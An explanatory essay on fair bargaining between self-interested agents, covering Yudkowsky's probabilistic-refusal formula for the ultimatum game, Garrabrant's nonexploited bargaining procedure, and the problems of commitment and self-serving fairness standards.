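Every agent in this society acts in its own interest. A light agent that asks for 30 is sure to get it. Asking for 50 is better only if more than 60 per cent of the dark agents it remembers asked for 50 or less. Since most of them asked for 70, the light agent asks for 30, and the dark agents learn to keep asking for 70.

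Equal division is still the most stable norm in the very long run, if errors are rare and agents have long memories and many possible partners. But agents can take an extremely long time to reach it. Even with only ten agents in each group, memories of ten encounters and a 10 per cent error rate, moves from a class system to equal division were too rare for Axtell and colleagues to study systematically.

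*Persistence of discrimination* (Weisbuch, 2018) reanalyses the model with a more elaborate account of how agents learn, and finds that existing biases grow stronger and last, but classes do not emerge spontaneously. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) surveys models of this kind and concludes that fairness is no longer the expected outcome once they include social groups. A shared standard can therefore be unfair even when it prevents conflict.

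### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Suppose Ann and Bob disagree about what is fair. Ann proposes how to divide 10 units of money, and Bob thinks each should get 5. If he refuses every lower offer, even a tiny honest disagreement makes them lose all 10 units. If he accepts every lower offer, Ann has no reason to offer him 5.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on decision theory and artificial intelligence, proposed a middle course. Bob accepts a low offer with a probability just small enough that Ann gains nothing by making it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, gives this formula for an offer q below 5:

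p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, Ann would expect exactly 5 from every low offer. With it, she expects slightly less the lower she goes.

| Offer to Bob | Chance that he accepts | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 83.2% | 4.99 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71.2% | 4.98 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 4.98 | 1.24 |
| 1 | 55.2% | 4.97 | 0.55 |

Bob accepts an offer of 4 with a probability just under 5/6. If Ann sincerely believes that 4.90 is fair and offers it, he accepts 98 per cent of the time, so on average they lose only 2 per cent of the total to the disagreement.

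The method doesn't require a common scale of utility. Suppose Ann and Bob divide their usual good, Ann proposes the Nash division, and Bob believes in the KS solution. He accepts with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or 93 per cent. If he believes in an equal split instead, the probability is just under 75 per cent. To calculate these probabilities, he needs to know how Ann ranks gambles, but not whether she enjoys the good more than he does.

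Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, applies the idea to four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. With the same payoffs as before, constant defection gives Ann and Bob 8 each and constant cooperation gives them 12 each. Ann considers (12, 12) fair. Bob thinks he deserves more and considers (11, 13) fair. This is slightly more than the game can provide, since Bob can get at most 12.67 if Ann gets 11, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

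| How they resolve the disagreement | Ann expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both insist, and both defect throughout | 8 | 8 |
| Ann gives in | 11 | 13 |
| Ann accepts Bob's proposal 80% of the time | 10.4 | 12 |
| Yudkowsky's compromise | 10 | 11 |
| Each gets what the other considers fair | 11 | 12 |

If Ann gives in, she rewards Bob for having a self-serving standard. Under Yudkowsky's compromise, Bob gets 11 instead of the 12 he would have got by accepting Ann's standard, and both agents still do better than under constant defection. Yudkowsky's general rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than under the fair one. Ann can prepare a list of fallback outcomes, each less fair to her and also worse for Bob.

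Stuart Armstrong suggested the last row, which is better for both agents than the compromise. Its weakness is that Bob gets 12 whatever he says is fair for Ann, so he could cut her payoff out of spite or threaten to do so. Even a small penalty for unfair claims would give him a reason not to.

Another way to limit the damage is to make failed bargaining less harmful. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between AI systems, plans to develop "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to bargaining strategies that make everyone better off whatever their original strategies, without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement on what is fair. Reducing the harm from failure is not enough by itself, because it can make unfair offers more rewarding. If Ann and Bob each got 1 unit after a refusal, an offer of 4 would earn Ann 5.16 on average under the old formula,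 more than a fair offer would. Bob would have to lower his acceptance probability to just under 80 per cent to remove her incentive to make the unfair offer.

### Nonexploited bargaining

Garrabrant, working with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal procedure for any number of agents. An outcome r specifies how likely each agent is to take each of its actions, and rᵢ is agent i's part of r. Each agent has a continuous utility function and a "fair set" Fᵢ, which contains the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. This set may include outcomes in which the agent exploits others.

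A fair set must meet one technical condition. There must be a rule fᵢ that assigns to each outcome a set of acceptable behaviours for agent i, such that

Fᵢ = {r : rᵢ is in fᵢ(r)}.

The set fᵢ(r) must never be empty and must contain every mixture of its members. As r varies, the limit of acceptable behaviours must also be acceptable. Because the set is never empty, an agent always has some response that keeps it from feeling exploited, whatever the others do. The procedure selects an outcome that lies in everyone's fair set and is Pareto-efficient among the outcomes that do.

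Garrabrant proves that such an outcome always exists. Together, the rules fᵢ satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so at least one outcome is acceptable to everyone. The set of these outcomes is closed and bounded, so we can pick the ones that are best for the first agent, then the ones among those that are best for the second, and so on. Any outcome that is better for one agent than the final choice is worse for another agent or outside somebody's fair set.

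In one example, Ann cooperates with probability p and Bob with probability q. Ann's utility is 2q − p and Bob's is 2p − q, so an agent who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other 2. If each feels exploited whenever the other gets more, only outcomes with p = q are acceptable to both. The best of these is full cooperation (p = q = 1), which gives each a utility of 1.

Now suppose each agent thinks it should cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore wants a payoff of 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for the other. An agent will accept less than 1.1 only if the other's payoff falls below 0.8 by at least a tenth of the first agent's loss. The procedure then has both cooperate with probability 23/30, and each gets about 0.77.

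The result is the same if only Ann has the self-serving standard and Bob insists on equality. Her standard then lowers her payoff from 1 to 0.77. But if Bob considers any outcome fair as long as he cooperates, the acceptable outcomes give Ann at least 1.1 and Bob at most 0.8. Bob could even get −1, which is worse than the 0 he would get from mutual defection, because the procedure protects agents only to the extent that their own standards do.

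### Would a self-interested agent refuse?

Once Ann has offered 4 of the 10 units, Bob gets 4 if he accepts but only 3.33 on average if he follows the formula. In a one-off game between self-interested agents, graded refusal is therefore an empty threat. To make the threat credible, Bob needs a binding commitment, a reputation to protect or a decision procedure that Ann can inspect.

Commitment can turn the negotiation into a race to commit first. If Ann has irrevocably offered 2 before she hears about Bob's formula, the formula can't change her offer. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* raised this objection to its account of Yudkowsky's method. The post also describes a trial at work, in which its author told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the best performance rating, with 90 per cent probability if he got an average one, and with 50 per cent probability if he was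 put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll or accept an offer to make the random draw verifiable, so the threat depended on the boss's trust.

If agents can read each other's code, Bob's planned refusals can influence Ann's offer before she makes it. Yudkowsky defends following such a plan even after a low offer arrives. Under his logical decision theory, an agent chooses its policy taking into account that others may have predicted it. He acknowledges that nobody has formally derived graded refusal from this theory, and *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, which applies it to voting, repeats the point. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, rejects a closely related theory by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Bob's owner doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a program that refuses according to the formula is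 a commitment as long as Ann can verify it and Bob cannot change it.

### What stops an agent from claiming too much?

Bob's owner could just as easily install a program that refuses anything below 9. Yudkowsky's answer is for Ann to randomise too. If she offers 9 at most 55 per cent of the time and otherwise makes an offer that the program refuses, the program earns no more than 4.95 on average, so the owner would have done better with one that accepts 5. But Ann must be able to commit too, because she gets 1 unit if she gives in and nothing if the program refuses her offer.

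Agents can also gain from self-serving standards if enough people give in to them. Suppose some responders accept any offer, the rest follow Yudkowsky's formula, and Ann can't tell which are which. She gains by offering 4 instead of 5 if more than about 1 per cent of responders accept any offer. If 10 per cent do, the others can remove her gain by accepting 4 no more than 81 per cent of the time instead of 83. This adjustment reduces their payoff only slightly, but they need to know roughly how many responders give in.

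Ann's penalty also has to be large enough to leave Bob worse off overall, counting his deals with other partners. If he can repeat the same unfair deal with many of them, the smaller gains may still add up to more than he would get from one fair deal.

A shared standard may be unfair even when nobody gains by departing from it. Suppose everyone believes that proposers deserve 9 of the 10 units. If Bob alone adopts the equal standard and Ann makes her usual offer of 1, he accepts it only 55 per cent of the time, so his expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.55. He benefits only if Ann learns of his policy and raises her offer, but if she regards it as an unfair demand, then by her own standard she should resist. Yudkowsky's proposal takes the fair division as given, so it would protect a 9–1 norm in the same way as an equal split.
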